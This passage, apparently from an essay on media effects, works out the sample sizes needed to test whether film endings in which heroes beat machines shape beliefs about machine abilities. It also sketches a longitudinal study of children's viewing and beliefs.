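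The smaller the effect researchers want to detect, the larger the groups they need. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is to divide 16 by the square of the expected difference, measured in standard deviations, to get the number of people needed in each group. Braddock and Dillard's average corresponds to a difference of about 0.35, which requires about 130 people per group. The difference in effect between two versions of one film should be smaller than that between a story and no story. Detecting a difference of 0.2 requires 400 people per group, or 1,200 for the three endings. If a quarter of participants failed to return after a month, the researchers would have to start with 1,600, nearly 30 times as many as in the experiment with *Robot & Frank*.

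A clear difference between the endings would show that a single story can produce the belief. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because adults have already seen dozens of films in which heroes beat machines, and one more may add nothing even if all of them together had a large influence. To look for such a gradual influence, researchers could follow several thousand children for years and regularly record what they watch and what they think machines can't do. If stories produce the belief, children who watch many such films should come to hold it after they start watching, whereas if the belief leads people to choose the films, it should come first.
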